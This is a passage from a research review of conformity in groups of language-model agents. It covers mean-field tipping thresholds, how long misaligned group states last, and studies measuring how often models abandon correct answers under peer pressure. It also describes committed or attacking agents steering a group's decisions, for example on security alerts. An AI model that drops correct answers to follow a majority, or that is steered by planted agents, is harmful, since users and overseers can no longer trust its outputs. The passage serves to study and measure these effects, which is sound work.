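Much of the difference comes from the rules. In the naming game, an agent hears from one other agent at a time, and a committed agent counts as much as any other in that encounter. An agent that has heard both names says each one half of the time, so the minority gains partial supporters before it has fully converted anyone. In the tanh model, an agent reads all the answers at once, sees that the minority is outnumbered and must choose one answer. The committed agents in the worked example also have to overcome the other agents' preference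 for A, whereas agents in the naming game have no built-in preference for either name.

The naming game has no adjustable conformity strength. In an unbiased group that follows the tanh equation, the threshold would be about 10% at a conformity strength of K = 1.55. It would be lower for K closer to 1 and higher for K above 1.55. The 10% threshold therefore depends on the rules the agents follow, and designers of agent groups cannot treat it as a general safety margin.

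Some rules produce no threshold. In the voter model, each agent copies one randomly chosen peer, so the chance of switching to A is proportional to A's share. A majority gets no extra weight, and nothing stops the group from drifting slowly towards the committed agents' opinion. *Critical mass effect in evolutionary games triggered by zealots* (2019) lists this among the models in which a vanishingly small committed share is enough to tip the group, while majority rule and the naming game need a finite one.

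Colaiori and Castellano traced the difference to what happens when supporters of A and B meet. If these meetings produce a net gain for A, even the smallest minority committed to A eventually wins everyone over. If they mostly leave people undecided, with no net gain for either side, the minority must exceed a finite threshold, at which the change is abrupt.

The threshold also depends on differences between individuals. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) reports naming-game thresholds from 10% to 40% when the strength of commitment varies across the population.

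*Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) calculates thresholds for a naming game played by small open-weight language models with a short memory of past encounters. For one pair of words and a DeepSeek model, a committed minority of 3% was enough to switch the group from one word to the other, but the reverse switch required more than 63%. The asymmetry in the table above is milder, with fifteen agents needed against the bias and six with it.

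When there are more than two options, a group that resists a direct change to a target option may still reach it in two steps, by moving to an intermediate option first. Flint and colleagues found that fewer than 10% of routes through one intermediate word needed fewer committed agents in total than the direct change.

### How long a metastable state lasts

A metastable state would last forever in an infinite group, but in a finite one, random choices eventually carry the group out of it. De Marzo and colleagues write that misaligned states can persist "indefinitely". This is accurate for the mean-field equation, but how long a state lasts in a real group depends on the group's size and on how deep the state is.

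The depth follows from a function of the collective opinion:

V(m) = −K·m²/2 − K·h·m + ((1 + m)/2)·ln((1 + m)/2) + ((1 − m)/2)·ln((1 − m)/2)

In a large group of N agents, the long-run probability that the opinion is near m is roughly proportional to e^(−N·V(m)). Above the boundary, V has a single minimum. In the metastable region it has two, one for each stable state, with a hill at the watershed between them. The group leaves a state only when a run of unlikely answers carries it over the hill.

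The average wait grows as e^(N·ΔV), where ΔV is the height of the hill above the low point. *Glauber dynamics on the Erdős-Rényi random graph* (den Hollander and Jovanovski, 2019) gives the full formula for the magnet, including a factor that multiplies the exponential and does not depend on N. The atoms in that paper follow a slightly different rule for changing direction, which affects this factor but not the exponent.

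For K = 2 and h = 0.1, V is −0.831 at the metastable state and −0.673 at the watershed, so ΔV is 0.158 per agent. Every four or five additional agents double the wait. The exponential is about 6 for eleven agents, 2,600 for fifty and 7 million for a hundred. If each agent revises its answer about once per round, multiplying by the factor in front gives an average wait of tens of rounds for eleven agents and more than ten thousand for fifty. The hill is much higher from the other side, at 0.54 per agent, so fifty agents that have settled on A would practically never switch to B by chance.

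Near the boundary, the theory can predict a metastable state that hardly holds a group at all. In the example of eleven agents at T = 0.8, ΔV is only 0.003, so the exponential would be about 20 even for a thousand agents. To predict that a group of a given size will stay where it is, an experimenter therefore needs to know the height of the hill, ΔV, as well as whether K and h lie inside the metastable region.

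It is hard to predict when a misaligned group will recover. Den Hollander and Jovanovski note that the waiting time in a large group follows an exponential distribution, which is memoryless. The expected remaining wait is therefore the same after a thousand rounds of misalignment as it was at the start.

Chance also makes the tipping point less sharp. In the worked example, the consensus on A still exists with twelve committed agents instead of fifteen, but the hill has shrunk to about 0.03 per ordinary agent, and a group of fifty would soon cross it. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in the naming game, where the time to consensus grows exponentially with group size below the threshold and logarithmically above it.

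A measured threshold depends on how long the experiment runs. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026) defines the critical share as the smallest at which at least half of the runs flip before the simulation ends, so a longer simulation could give a lower figure for the same agents.

The standard theory of such escapes goes back to the physicist Hendrik Kramers, who in 1940 calculated how a particle shaken by heat gets over a barrier. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) cites this work only to justify treating a group's average behaviour and its rare excursions as separate questions. It does not fit an escape model or derive a law for the waiting time before an escape.

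The groups that Magistrali and Shani tested may have only one stable state. Twelve copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, decided whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert, and each remembered its last five encounters. Magistrali and Shani estimated how an agent's choice depended on that memory and found that the slope of the group's response was at most 0.90. If the slope is below 1 everywhere, the response curve crosses the diagonal only once, so the group has a single stable state and attackers can shift its opinion only while they are present. When the experimenters replaced the attackers with honest agents, average behaviour returned to about its earlier level.

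The estimate is somewhat uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.78 to 1.02. When Magistrali and Shani recalculated the limit for a sampling temperature of 0.5 instead of 0.7, it rose to 1.03, which no longer rules out a second stable state. However, they did not run any groups at the lower temperature.

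## Measurements of how strongly single agents follow a majority

Whether a group can keep an answer its members are biased against depends on their conformity K and bias h. Both describe a single agent, so researchers can measure them without running a group. They show one agent a list of peer answers, record its reply, and repeat this with different majorities.

### Response curves for a group of fifty

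De Marzo and colleagues measured how strongly single agents follow a majority, using nine models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Most pairs are political or social, such as "open borders" and "closed borders", and six are trivial, such as pizza and pasta. In each query, they showed an agent the opinions of the other 49 agents in a group of 50, with new random names and in a new order, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. Agents had no memory of earlier queries.

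For each model and pair, they estimated how often an agent chose opinion A at each level of support and fitted the curve from the theory:

P(A) = ½·(1 + tanh[K(m + h)])

A steep curve means strong conformity, and a curve shifted to one side means a bias. De Marzo and colleagues report a good fit for almost all combinations. When they rescaled each curve by its own K and h, the curves coincided. This is a fairly lenient test, because each curve has two adjustable numbers and many S-shaped curves look alike after rescaling. But the result does count against some simpler rules, because agents that each copied one random peer would produce a straight line, and agents that ignored the list would produce a flat one.

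The prompt names the two opinions only in the list of agents, so if all the listed agents agree, the other opinion does not appear in the prompt. An agent could hardly choose it, and the simulation discards replies that match neither opinion. A unanimous group is therefore likely to stay unanimous for longer than the fitted curve predicts.

### How many opinion pairs allow lasting misalignment

For Gemma 3 27B, more than 60% of the opinion pairs lay in the metastable region, where K is above 1 and the bias is below the boundary h_c. The share was about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with thinking switched off and about 30% for GPT-5 mini at minimal reasoning effort. De Marzo and colleagues call these two models Gemini and ChatGPT and give the versions in their table of settings. Both are small models and were more than a year old by late 2026, so these shares may not hold for the leading models.

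The shares count the pairs on which a group would stay misaligned if pushed there. To check the prediction, De Marzo and colleagues picked 20 random pairs per model and ran ten simulations of each, starting with 95% of the agents on the side the bias opposes. Groups tended to stay misaligned if the pair was inside the predicted region and to recover if it was outside. The quirk in the prompt may have prolonged some misaligned states, but it cannot explain why groups recovered on other pairs.

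A model's vulnerability can depend on the question. Groups of Gemma 3 27B agents always ended up supporting renewable energy over fossil fuels, whatever the starting list. But when the choice was between gender self-identification and biological sex classification, and 70% of the agents started on biological sex classification, some groups settled on one option and some on the other. Groups of Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, always returned to self-identification.

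Most models are also biased in the same direction. The fitted biases of most pairs of models were positively correlated across topics, and the correlations were stronger within a model family than between families.

### Prompt wording and model size

De Marzo and colleagues tested five introductions to the list on three models and three opinion pairs. Besides the original, one called the peers "fellow AI assistants", one presented the list as a survey, another presented it as a group discussion, and one was a bare instruction. The S-shaped curve appeared every time, but K and h changed enough that some pairs could move into or out of the region where misalignment persists. The 60% figure for Gemma 3 27B therefore applies to one wording. All five versions used the same list format and closing instruction, and none gave the peers' reasons.

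To study the effect of model size, De Marzo and colleagues compared a larger and a smaller model in each of three families, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Qwen2.5. The larger model had the higher K on most opinion pairs in every family, but the difference was pronounced only in Qwen2.5. The larger Qwen2.5 model also had much weaker biases than the smaller one, which makes misalignment easier to sustain, while the larger Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models had slightly stronger biases. De Marzo and colleagues expect the problem to get worse as models become more capable. Their three comparisons are weak evidence for that, because the larger models were little more than twice the size of the smaller ones.

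### Questions with right answers

Unlike most of these opinion pairs, the questions in BenchForm have objectively right and wrong answers. The benchmark, built by Weng and colleagues, consists of 3,299 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. The tested model first answers alone, then answers after six scripted peers who are all right (the Correct Guidance protocol) or all wrong (Wrong Guidance). Two further protocols add a history of earlier questions. In Trust, the peers answer the earlier questions correctly and then give a wrong answer. In Doubt, they answer the earlier questions wrongly and then give the right answer.

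The table shows how often peers changed the models' answers, in percent.

| Model | Wrong answers corrected when peers are right | Right answers lost when peers are wrong | Right answers lost when peers are wrong after a correct record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | 98.7 | 95.3 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2 72B | 56.1 | 28.9 | 30.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 70.9 | 61.1 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3 70B | 35.9 | 14.7 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.3 | 35.3 | 31.5 |
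| Llama 3.1 70B | 12.0 | 9.2 | 15.6 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 29.0 | 10.0 | 15.3 |

Qwen2 7B adopted nearly every answer its peers gave, right or wrong. The larger models in each family kept many more of their correct answers, but most of them also accepted fewer corrections. Among the other models, GPT-4o gave up 24.4% of its correct answers when its peers were wrong, and Gemma 2 27B gave up 39.7%. Llama 3 70B was much more likely to follow wrong peers that had answered earlier questions correctly, but the smallest models were not.

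Weng and colleagues report the highest average conformity rate, 47.2% across five large models, for the Doubt protocol, in which the peers' final answer is correct. A model that would have been right alone but answers wrongly in this protocol has moved away from the majority, so the rate measures distrust and provides little information about K.

Two models were asked to explain their answers in 514 cases where peers had apparently changed them. Llama 3 70B acknowledged the peers' influence in 160 of 254 cases, and Qwen2 72B in only 7 of 260. Asking a model why it gave an answer is therefore a poor substitute for comparing its answers with and without peers.

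### Conformity in newer models

Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, tested 23 open-weight models released between 2023 and 2026. The questions came from MMLU, which covers general knowledge; GPQA, which covers difficult science; and SimpleQA, which asks for short facts without offering options. The table gives the average percentage of a model's correct answers that it changed to the peers' wrong one.

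| What the peers say | MMLU | GPQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, wrong | 11.2 | 36.5 | 42.5 |
| Three wrong, one right | 15.3 | 46.0 | 54.9 |
| Four wrong | 22.8 | 54.8 | 71.0 |
| Four wrong and "absolutely certain" | 18.6 | 48.2 | 58.3 |
| Four wrong, with a one-line reason | 24.9 | 54.9 | 74.2 |

The effect grew with the number of wrong peers, but claims of certainty reduced it. In 84% to 89% of the cases where models abandoned an answer, they switched to the one the peers had named, so the longer prompt had not simply confused them.

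Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses. A model guessing at random on a four-option question is right a quarter of the time but has no basis for keeping its answer. Hussain and Nielbo therefore looked separately at answers that the model had kept against one wrong peer. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of these on MMLU and 34.4% on GPQA.

Not all recent models resist a majority better than older ones do. Of two released in 2026, Qwen3.6 35B-A3B abandoned 3.4% of its correct MMLU answers when four peers answered wrongly, and Granite 4.1 30B abandoned 21.5%. On SimpleQA, the rates were 43.8% and 78.9%, respectively. Across all 23 models, the MMLU rate ranged from 1.8% to 83.7%, so an average conformity rate is a poor guide to any particular model.

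### Why larger models can seem both more and less conformist

BenchForm suggests that larger models conform less, De Marzo and colleagues found slightly more conformity in them, and Hussain and Nielbo found no relation with size. These results may be compatible, because the studies measure different things. De Marzo and colleagues estimate K separately from the bias, B. On a question with a right answer, the pull towards that answer is part of B, and the share of right answers that a model loses depends on both K and B.

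Suppose a small model has K = 1.5 and a pull of B = 1 towards the right one of two answers. By the mean-field formula, it answers correctly 88% of the time when its peers are evenly split and 27% when they are all wrong. A larger model with K = 2 and B = 3 is correct more than 99% of the time with an even split and 88% with unanimously wrong peers. The larger model loses far fewer answers although its K is higher, because it knows the answer better. (The values are invented for illustration.)

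The data fit this explanation. Hussain and Nielbo found that models with higher accuracy on MMLU conformed less (a correlation of −0.64). Across MMLU's 57 subjects, the correlation between average accuracy and conformity was −0.92. In the twelve models tested in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, size strongly predicted how many questions a model could solve alone but had no statistically significant relation to conformity. Using a larger model may therefore reduce conformity in debates about arithmetic but not in debates about matters of taste.

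### Who the peers are

Language models often repeat text from their prompts, so an agent given a list that states one opinion 40 times might repeat that opinion without any social influence. Hussain and Nielbo acknowledge that they had no neutral control prompt to rule out a general sensitivity to added text.

*LLMs Trust Their Own* partly tests whether models simply copy the answers they see. When seven scripted peers gave the same wrong answer to a question that the model had solved alone, the model adopted it 13.3% of the time. The experimenters then told the model that it belonged to "Group Blue" and labelled the peers as Blue or Green. The model conformed 16.4% of the time with Blue peers and 4.2% of the time with Green peers. The peers' answers were identical in both cases, so simple copying cannot explain the difference.

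Labels with real meaning also affected conformity. Models adopted wrong answers from peers labelled as AI assistants 17.4% of the time, compared with 11.8% for peers labelled as humans. The prompt that De Marzo and colleagues used for their main results described the peers as AI, which may have raised their estimates of K somewhat. K therefore depends on how a prompt describes the group as well as on the model.

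In the same experiments, replacing one wrong peer with a right one did not always reduce conformity, although the tanh curve implies that it should. Averaged over all twelve models, the replacement made no significant difference. Five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters conformed more, while all four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less. A right dissenter may have helped in Hussain and Nielbo's tests because nearly all the models had more than 14 billion parameters and the dissenter was one of only four peers.

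### Knowing better and fitting in

Social psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people follow a majority because others may know better, from normative conformity, in which they follow it to fit in or avoid conflict. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) looked for both in six models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5.1. Nobody can directly observe a wish to fit in, so they tested which sentences in a prompt made a model switch its vote.

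Each agent took part in an imaginary meeting of 20 people choosing a fruit to display in a room. The prompt gave the agent a private preference, such as an apple, and stated that the peers it had asked preferred a banana. To test normative conformity, the experimenters changed one sentence to make the ballot secret or public. In other versions, the vote would count in a performance review, or the agent would continue to work with the same people. To test informational conformity, the experimenters told the agent that the peers had seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting.

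With four peers, making the ballot public increased conformity in four of the six models. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to a public ballot but switched much more often when the vote would count in a review. The peers' extra knowledge raised conformity in every model except Llama 3.1 8B, which none of the changes affected. Bito and colleagues conclude that up to five of the six models show normative as well as informational conformity.

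Each prompt ran 120 times, but five of the models had a temperature of 0 or 0.1, at which repeated runs mostly give the same reply. The rates therefore describe answers to one question about fruit more than a general tendency. The sentence about a performance review may also have led the model to vote with the team because a sensible employee would, rather than because of a tendency to conform.

Bito and colleagues found that four models also followed a speaker more often when given a history in which others had repeatedly backed that speaker. When another speaker wore a shirt of the same colour as the influential speaker's, three models followed this other speaker more often and one less often.

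Bito and colleagues also examined the internal activity of Llama 3.1 70B, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. They took the activity just before the model produced its first word and subtracted the activity under a secret ballot from that under a public one. They did the same for uninformed and informed peers, and compared the directions of the two differences. The directions were slightly opposed up to about layer 25 and became much more similar only in the last five layers. They suggest that the two kinds of conformity have different internal causes and converge when the model produces its answer.

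But one comparison changes a sentence about ballots and the other changes a sentence about walls and lighting, so the early layers might differ because of the wording, even if neither sentence affected conformity. A stronger test would add or remove one of these directions inside the model and check whether the model's vote changes. Bito and colleagues describe this analysis as ongoing.

### Replies with reasoning

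In nearly all of these experiments, the model had to answer at once. De Marzo and colleagues turned thinking off or set it to the minimum in models that offered it. The lists in the prompts also contained no arguments. Even the "reason" in Hussain and Nielbo's prompts says only that the answer fits the standard interpretation. In a debate, an agent can read an argument, find a mistake in it and reply, so a K measured from bare lists may not apply to debates.

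Two studies from 2026 repeated their tests, this time asking the models to reason before answering. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, this cut conformity to wrong peers from 13.3% to 6.7% and removed most of the effect of group labels. The models were small or medium-sized and from older families, the newest being Gemma 3.

Hussain and Nielbo also measured how often a model accepted a correction when its peers were right. On MMLU subjects where a model can work out the answer, such as mathematics and physics, reasoning raised the share of correct answers that models kept against wrong peers from 70.7% to 77.9%, and the share of corrections they accepted from 62.9% to 72.5%. On subjects that depend on recall, reasoning made no clear difference. On GPQA and SimpleQA, models that reasoned kept more of their correct answers but accepted fewer corrections.

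They divided the subjects into these two groups after noticing the pattern, which weakens the result. A rater unfamiliar with the study later assigned 56 of the 57 subjects the same way, so the division at least follows a clear rule. The result also makes sense, because working through a calculation gives a model evidence that did not come from its peers, while thinking longer about a forgotten date does not.

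Asking a model to reason is different from the built-in thinking mode of newer models. One model in Hussain and Nielbo's pool, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, always reasons before it answers. Four wrong peers overturned 5.1% of its correct answers on MMLU and 57.6% on SimpleQA, compared with averages of 22.8% and 71.0%. Because this is only one model, its lower rates may be due to something other than reasoning.

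Evidence from an actual debate suggests the opposite. In *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), five copies of Qwen3 8B in thinking mode had a pairwise correlation of 0.983 after debating hard MMLU questions, compared with 0.911 for Qwen2.5 7B, which has no thinking mode. But Qwen3 8B also answered 87% of the questions correctly on its own, compared with 56% for Qwen2.5 7B, so its copies may have agreed more often because they were right. A cleaner comparison would switch thinking on and off in the same model, with the same questions and peers.

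## Debate experiments on temperature and biased consensus

Okawa ran debates on four tasks at a range of sampling temperatures and found that groups at lower temperatures agreed more strongly on a biased answer. Two of the tasks, recommending investments and judging chatbot answers, are realistic. In the other two, neither answer is better. A low temperature alone can make biased agents agree, so a strong final consensus does not show that the debate caused it.

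### Portfolios and verdicts

In the investment task, ten agents running GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, each divided $10,000 among five assets of their choice to form a diversified portfolio, and explained the plan in a sentence or two. They then read one another's proposals and revised their own, for seven rounds in total. Okawa measured bias as the share of the money in US assets, and performance as the portfolio's return minus that of a fund that tracks the world's stock markets. Okawa ran each setting 50 times.

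In the judging task, six agents chose the better of two chatbot answers, one from GPT-3.5 and one from GPT-4. The 148 pairs of answers came from MT-Bench, a benchmark with human ratings. All six agents ran the same model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Bias was their tendency to prefer their own model's answer, and performance was their agreement with the human raters.

At a temperature of 0.1, both kinds of group settled on a biased consensus within one or two rounds. At 0.8 and 1.4, they were less likely to. Bias was higher and performance lower at temperatures below about 0.5. Okawa describes the change as a sharp transition in which a temperature shift of about 0.1 can trigger an unfair decision.

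However, even the groups at the highest temperatures were strongly biased. In a variant where agents remembered only the previous round, the bias at T = 1.5 was 0.92 for portfolios and 0.89 for verdicts. Neither measure can exceed 1, so lowering the temperature could have raised the bias by at most 0.08 for portfolios and 0.11 for verdicts.

Both measures also count some reasonable choices as bias. US companies make up more than half of the world's stock market by value, so a portfolio that mirrored the market would score above 0.5. In the judging task, the groups with a bias of 0.89 agreed with human raters 87% of the time. If 0.89 is the share of votes for the judges' own model, the raters must have preferred that model at least 76% of the time, and most of the votes counted as self-preference agreed with the raters.

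The returns are weak evidence that biased portfolios perform worse. They cover five weeks, from 7 December 2025 to 12 January 2026, and all 50 runs faced the same market. The error bars therefore reflect randomness in the agents but not in the market. A portfolio with fewer US shares would look better in any five weeks when US shares returned less than shares elsewhere. Okawa acknowledges that the period is short.

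### Symbols and names

The artificial tasks, in which agents choose between O and I or between Jane and John, gave Okawa more control. In the name task, agents assign the first job in one of 33 short scenarios from *Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions* (Borah and Mihalcea, 2024). From the second round on, agents receive the list of the others' answers with the instruction "Update your answer."

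Okawa scored John as +1 and Jane as −1, so the measured bias is a preference for one of the names. That preference can fit a stereotype or go against one depending on the task. For example, choosing Jane fits a stereotype when the task is arranging the food, but not when it is coordinating security, where the choice goes against one.

Okawa's main results are phase diagrams for GPT-4.1 Nano, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek V3. They show the strength of the final consensus, |m|, for each combination of temperature and logit bias. A large logit bias produced near-unanimity. A small one also did so at low temperatures, but groups remained divided at high temperatures. A separate plot of the name task shows that groups of Llama 3.1 405B agents at low temperature came close to unanimity within a few rounds.

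The theoretical curves follow these results well, but they are not independent predictions. Okawa estimated conformity and bias from the debates themselves, started each calculation from the collective opinion observed in the first round, and included an adjustable constant for the noise. A close match therefore shows that the equation can describe these debates, and says less about whether it could forecast new ones. (A test with mixed groups did use parameters estimated from other groups.)

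The samples are small. In one comparison with eleven agents, six rounds and a temperature of 1.2, most predictions fell within the error bars, but this is a lenient test because the bars show the standard deviation across only ten runs. Other settings had 20 runs.

The stated dates are also wrong. Okawa writes that all experiments ran between October 2024 and January 2025, but they used a version of GPT-4.1 Nano from April 2025 and a Mistral model from December 2025. The years are probably off by one. This matters little for the results, because the paper lists the exact version of each model.

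### The first round against the last

A group without any conformity could produce a similar phase diagram. The table compares the collective opinions of two groups, calculated for illustration from the mean-field equation without noise. The first is the earlier example of eleven agents, with a conformity of 0.1 per peer and a bias of 0.05. Agents in the second ignore each other but have a bias of 0.3.

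| Temperature | Conforming group, round 1 | Conforming group, round 7 | Independent group, every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.54 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Both groups go from nearly divided to nearly unanimous as the temperature falls, so they are easy to confuse if one looks only at the last round. They differ in the first round. At T = 0.1, the independent agents already agree in that round, while the conforming agents reach unanimity only after seeing each other's answers. The comparison works best when the bias is weak, because a strongly biased group may be close to unanimity in round 1 and have little room to change.

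Okawa plots bias by round for both realistic tasks, and consensus by round for Llama 3.1 405B in the name task. At low temperatures, the curves rise over the first few rounds, so at least part of the agreement developed during the debate. But Okawa does not give the first-round values as numbers, and the phase diagrams show only the last round. Okawa also notes that agents' responses are very similar at low temperatures, which suggests that some of the agreement existed from the start.

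Even a clear rise between rounds would not prove conformity, because after the first round the prompt also tells agents to update, or "revise and improve", their answer. Some agents might change their answer even if the prompt contained no peer answers. Okawa's experiments cannot rule this out because they had no control group that received the same instruction without seeing peer answers.

### Fitted conformity of each model family

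Okawa estimated conformity and bias from the changes between rounds, and both differed by model family. In the name task, the Llama models and one Qwen model had positive conformity and little gender bias. DeepSeek V3 had the strongest conformity and leaned towards Jane. The GPT-4.1 models had negative conformity, and their biases varied widely. Biases were smaller in the symbol task, but conformity was similar.

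The negative estimates conflict with Okawa's explanation of the phase diagrams. Groups of GPT-4.1 Nano agents, like those of some other models, approached unanimity at low temperature. If conformity was negative, only bias could have produced this agreement, and debate would have weakened it. For example, agents with a bias of 0.3 and a total conformity of −0.1 would settle at a collective opinion of 0.97 at T = 0.1, slightly below the 0.995 they would reach without seeing each other's opinions.

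Okawa interprets the negative values as weaker conformity, but also says that groups of three GPT-4.1 agents strongly amplify weak biases. Under the equation, a group with negative conformity would dampen a bias, so either the estimates are wrong or the consensus in the GPT groups came from the agents' own bias.

The wording of the prompt may have distorted the estimates. An agent that reads a list of mostly O's and is told to update might take the instruction as a request for something different. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that wording matters even without peers. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when they showed it an earlier answer and asked it to answer again, and 16.7% when they explicitly asked it to reconsider. De Marzo and colleagues, using their own prompts, measured positive conformity in GPT-5 mini on many opinion pairs, so aversion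 to the majority is probably not a fixed trait of OpenAI's models.

The method can also overestimate conformity. If agents favour John in one scenario and Jane in another, the majority in one round predicts the majority in the next even if no agent influences any other. This correlation would inflate the conformity estimate in a fit that assumes the same bias for all scenarios. The symbol task has no scenarios but gave similar estimates, which suggests this error is small.

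Persistence creates a similar problem in debates where agents can see their own last answer. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, distinguish agents that defer to their peers from agents that stick to their own previous answers. If every agent repeats its last answer, the group's opinion stays the same from round to round, and an equation that contains only the group's opinion counts this as conformity. Separating persistence from conformity requires records of individual agents' answers.

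### Debates with a control group

Nobody appears to have independently replicated Okawa's temperature experiments. *The Cost of Consensus* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) is the closest outside test. It ran three-round debates with ten copies of a small model. One control group revised its answers without input from peers. In another, agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, which shows the effect of a longer prompt.

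The questions were hard arithmetic problems (GSM-Hard) and university-level questions in subjects such as physics and formal logic (MMLU-Hard). Bertalanič and Fortuna shuffled the order of the multiple-choice options so that a shared preference for a letter would not look like agreement. The table shows the average percentage of agents that gave the group's most common answer in the last round, at a temperature of 0.4.

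| Questions | Model | Debate | No peers | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B | 83.5 | 73.0 | 71.4 |
| GSM-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 67.6 | 46.5 | 40.1 |
| GSM-Hard | Ministral 3 8B | 42.3 | 55.2 | 48.7 |
| MMLU-Hard | Qwen2.5 7B | 90.1 | 81.7 | 80.5 |
| MMLU-Hard | Llama 3.1 8B | 79.6 | 64.0 | 62.1 |
| MMLU-Hard | Ministral 3 8B | 83.5 | 84.1 | 81.2 |

Agreement clearly increased when Qwen and Llama agents saw their peers' responses. For Ministral agents, seeing these responses made almost no difference on MMLU-Hard and reduced agreement on GSM-Hard, where the agents abandoned 70% of their correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning.

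First-round figures are also available for Qwen. On GSM-Hard, agreement rose 25.1 points during the debate, from 58.4% to 83.5%. Agents that revised alone reached 73.0%, so 14.6 of those points would probably have come without peers. On MMLU-Hard, agreement rose from 87.2% to 90.1% during the debate but fell to 81.7% when agents revised alone. Comparing the first round with the last would therefore overstate the influence of peers on GSM-Hard and understate it on MMLU-Hard.

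Bertalanič and Fortuna repeated the Qwen debates at a higher temperature of 0.7. On GSM-Hard, this lowered first-round agreement by 8.9 points but last-round agreement by only 1.0, so the debate added more agreement at the higher temperature (33.0 points) than at the lower one (25.1 points). On MMLU-Hard, it added about three points at both. The GSM-Hard result is the opposite of what one would expect if a lower temperature mainly strengthened conformity. But the test covers only one small model and a narrow range of temperatures, and the agents' tendency to move toward correct answers may have hidden the effect.

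The extra agreement after a debate did not make the groups more accurate, so it would have misled an observer who took it as a sign of reliability. On GSM-Hard, the Qwen agents' most common answer was right 58.8% of the time after a debate and 61.0% when the agents revised alone. On MMLU-Hard, the figures were 60.7% and 66.7%.

Hao and colleagues applied the same kind of control to individual answers. Five GPT-4o agents answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU benchmark. When they disagreed on a question, each agent then revised its first answer in three separate conditions: without peers, after seeing its peers' choices, and after seeing both their choices and their reasoning.

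Without peers, the GPT-4o agents changed 37% of their answers. After seeing their peers' choices, they changed 47%, but more than half of those answers had also changed without peers. Of the answers that stayed the same without peers, the agents changed 29% to a peer's answer after seeing the peers' choices. So GPT-4o does follow its peers, but counting every changed answer as conformity would greatly overstate how often.

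Of the 960 switches in this last group, 349 corrected a mistake, 295 replaced a right answer with a wrong one, and 316 replaced one wrong answer with another. The share of answers that changed without peers ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 74% for Qwen3-Plus, so a correction for repeated questioning measured on one model is of little use for another.

The five agents in these experiments had identical prompts and a temperature of 0, yet they disagreed on 1,048 of the 4,900 questions, or 21%. Setting the temperature to 0 evidently did not remove all randomness from the service that ran the model, which is a further reason to doubt that the temperature setting measures all the noise in a debate.

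### Other studies of amplification

The idea that discussion can strengthen a shared bias predates Okawa's experiments. In the original study of the job scenarios, Borah and Mihalcea gave each agent a name and a gender. The agents first divided a list of tasks among the characters without seeing each other's proposals. They then discussed the proposals for two rounds and made a final one. The bias score is the share of proposals that followed stereotypes minus the share that reversed them.

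| Model | Model alone | Before discussion | After discussion | Before, all wanting one task | After, all wanting one task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.27 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.62 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

The score rose in every discussion, but only slightly for GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B in the ordinary version. The largest increases came when the experimenters privately told every agent to claim the same task. That instruction pushed the first proposals away from the usual stereotypes, so some of the later increase may only be a return to the model's normal behaviour. GPT-4's score of 0.49 is doubtful because the three shares used to calculate it add up to 117%.

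GPT-4 was also more biased alone than after either kind of discussion. Discussion amplified the agents' bias relative to their own first proposals, but a developer who replaced a single GPT-4 with this group would have seen less bias.

Oh, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents*, studied debate using Fibonacci Nim, a game with a provably best move. Players take turns removing objects from a pile, and each may take at most twice as many as the opponent just took. The researchers estimated how often a model chose each move before a debate and again after three rounds. Every move chosen in more than half of the answers before the debate had a larger share afterward, whether it was the best move or a losing one.

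They explain this with a simple model of two agents in discussion. If both propose the same move, they keep it. If they disagree, the chance that a move wins is equal to its share before the debate, p(0):

p(t+1) = p(t)² + 2·p(t)·(1 − p(t))·p(0)

After three rounds, a move that starts with 40% of the answers falls to 26%, one that starts with 60% rises to 74%, and one that starts with 80% rises to 98%. The formula fits the measured shares with an average error of −2.5%.

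Unlike the tanh equation, this model has no critical conformity or temperature. Any initial majority grows, however small, and the agents' original preference settles every dispute. Because this simple rule fits the data, amplification alone is poor evidence for a critical threshold. Oh and colleagues also did not compare these debates with agents that revised their answers alone, so repeated questioning may explain some of the increase.

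*An Empirical Study of Group Conformity in Multi-Agent Systems*, by Choi, Kim and colleagues, found a similar drift in political debates. In more than 2,500 simulated debates on five contentious topics, centrist agents came to adopt specific stances.

Bias may also determine which opinion a group settles on. In *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026) let agents exchange messages over several rounds and scored the opinion in each message. Disagreement shrank exponentially, in line with a classical model in which people repeatedly average their neighbours' opinions. But the final consensus differed from that model's forecast and depended little on the agents' initial opinions. A bias shared by all the agents would have that effect by pulling groups with different initial opinions towards the same one.

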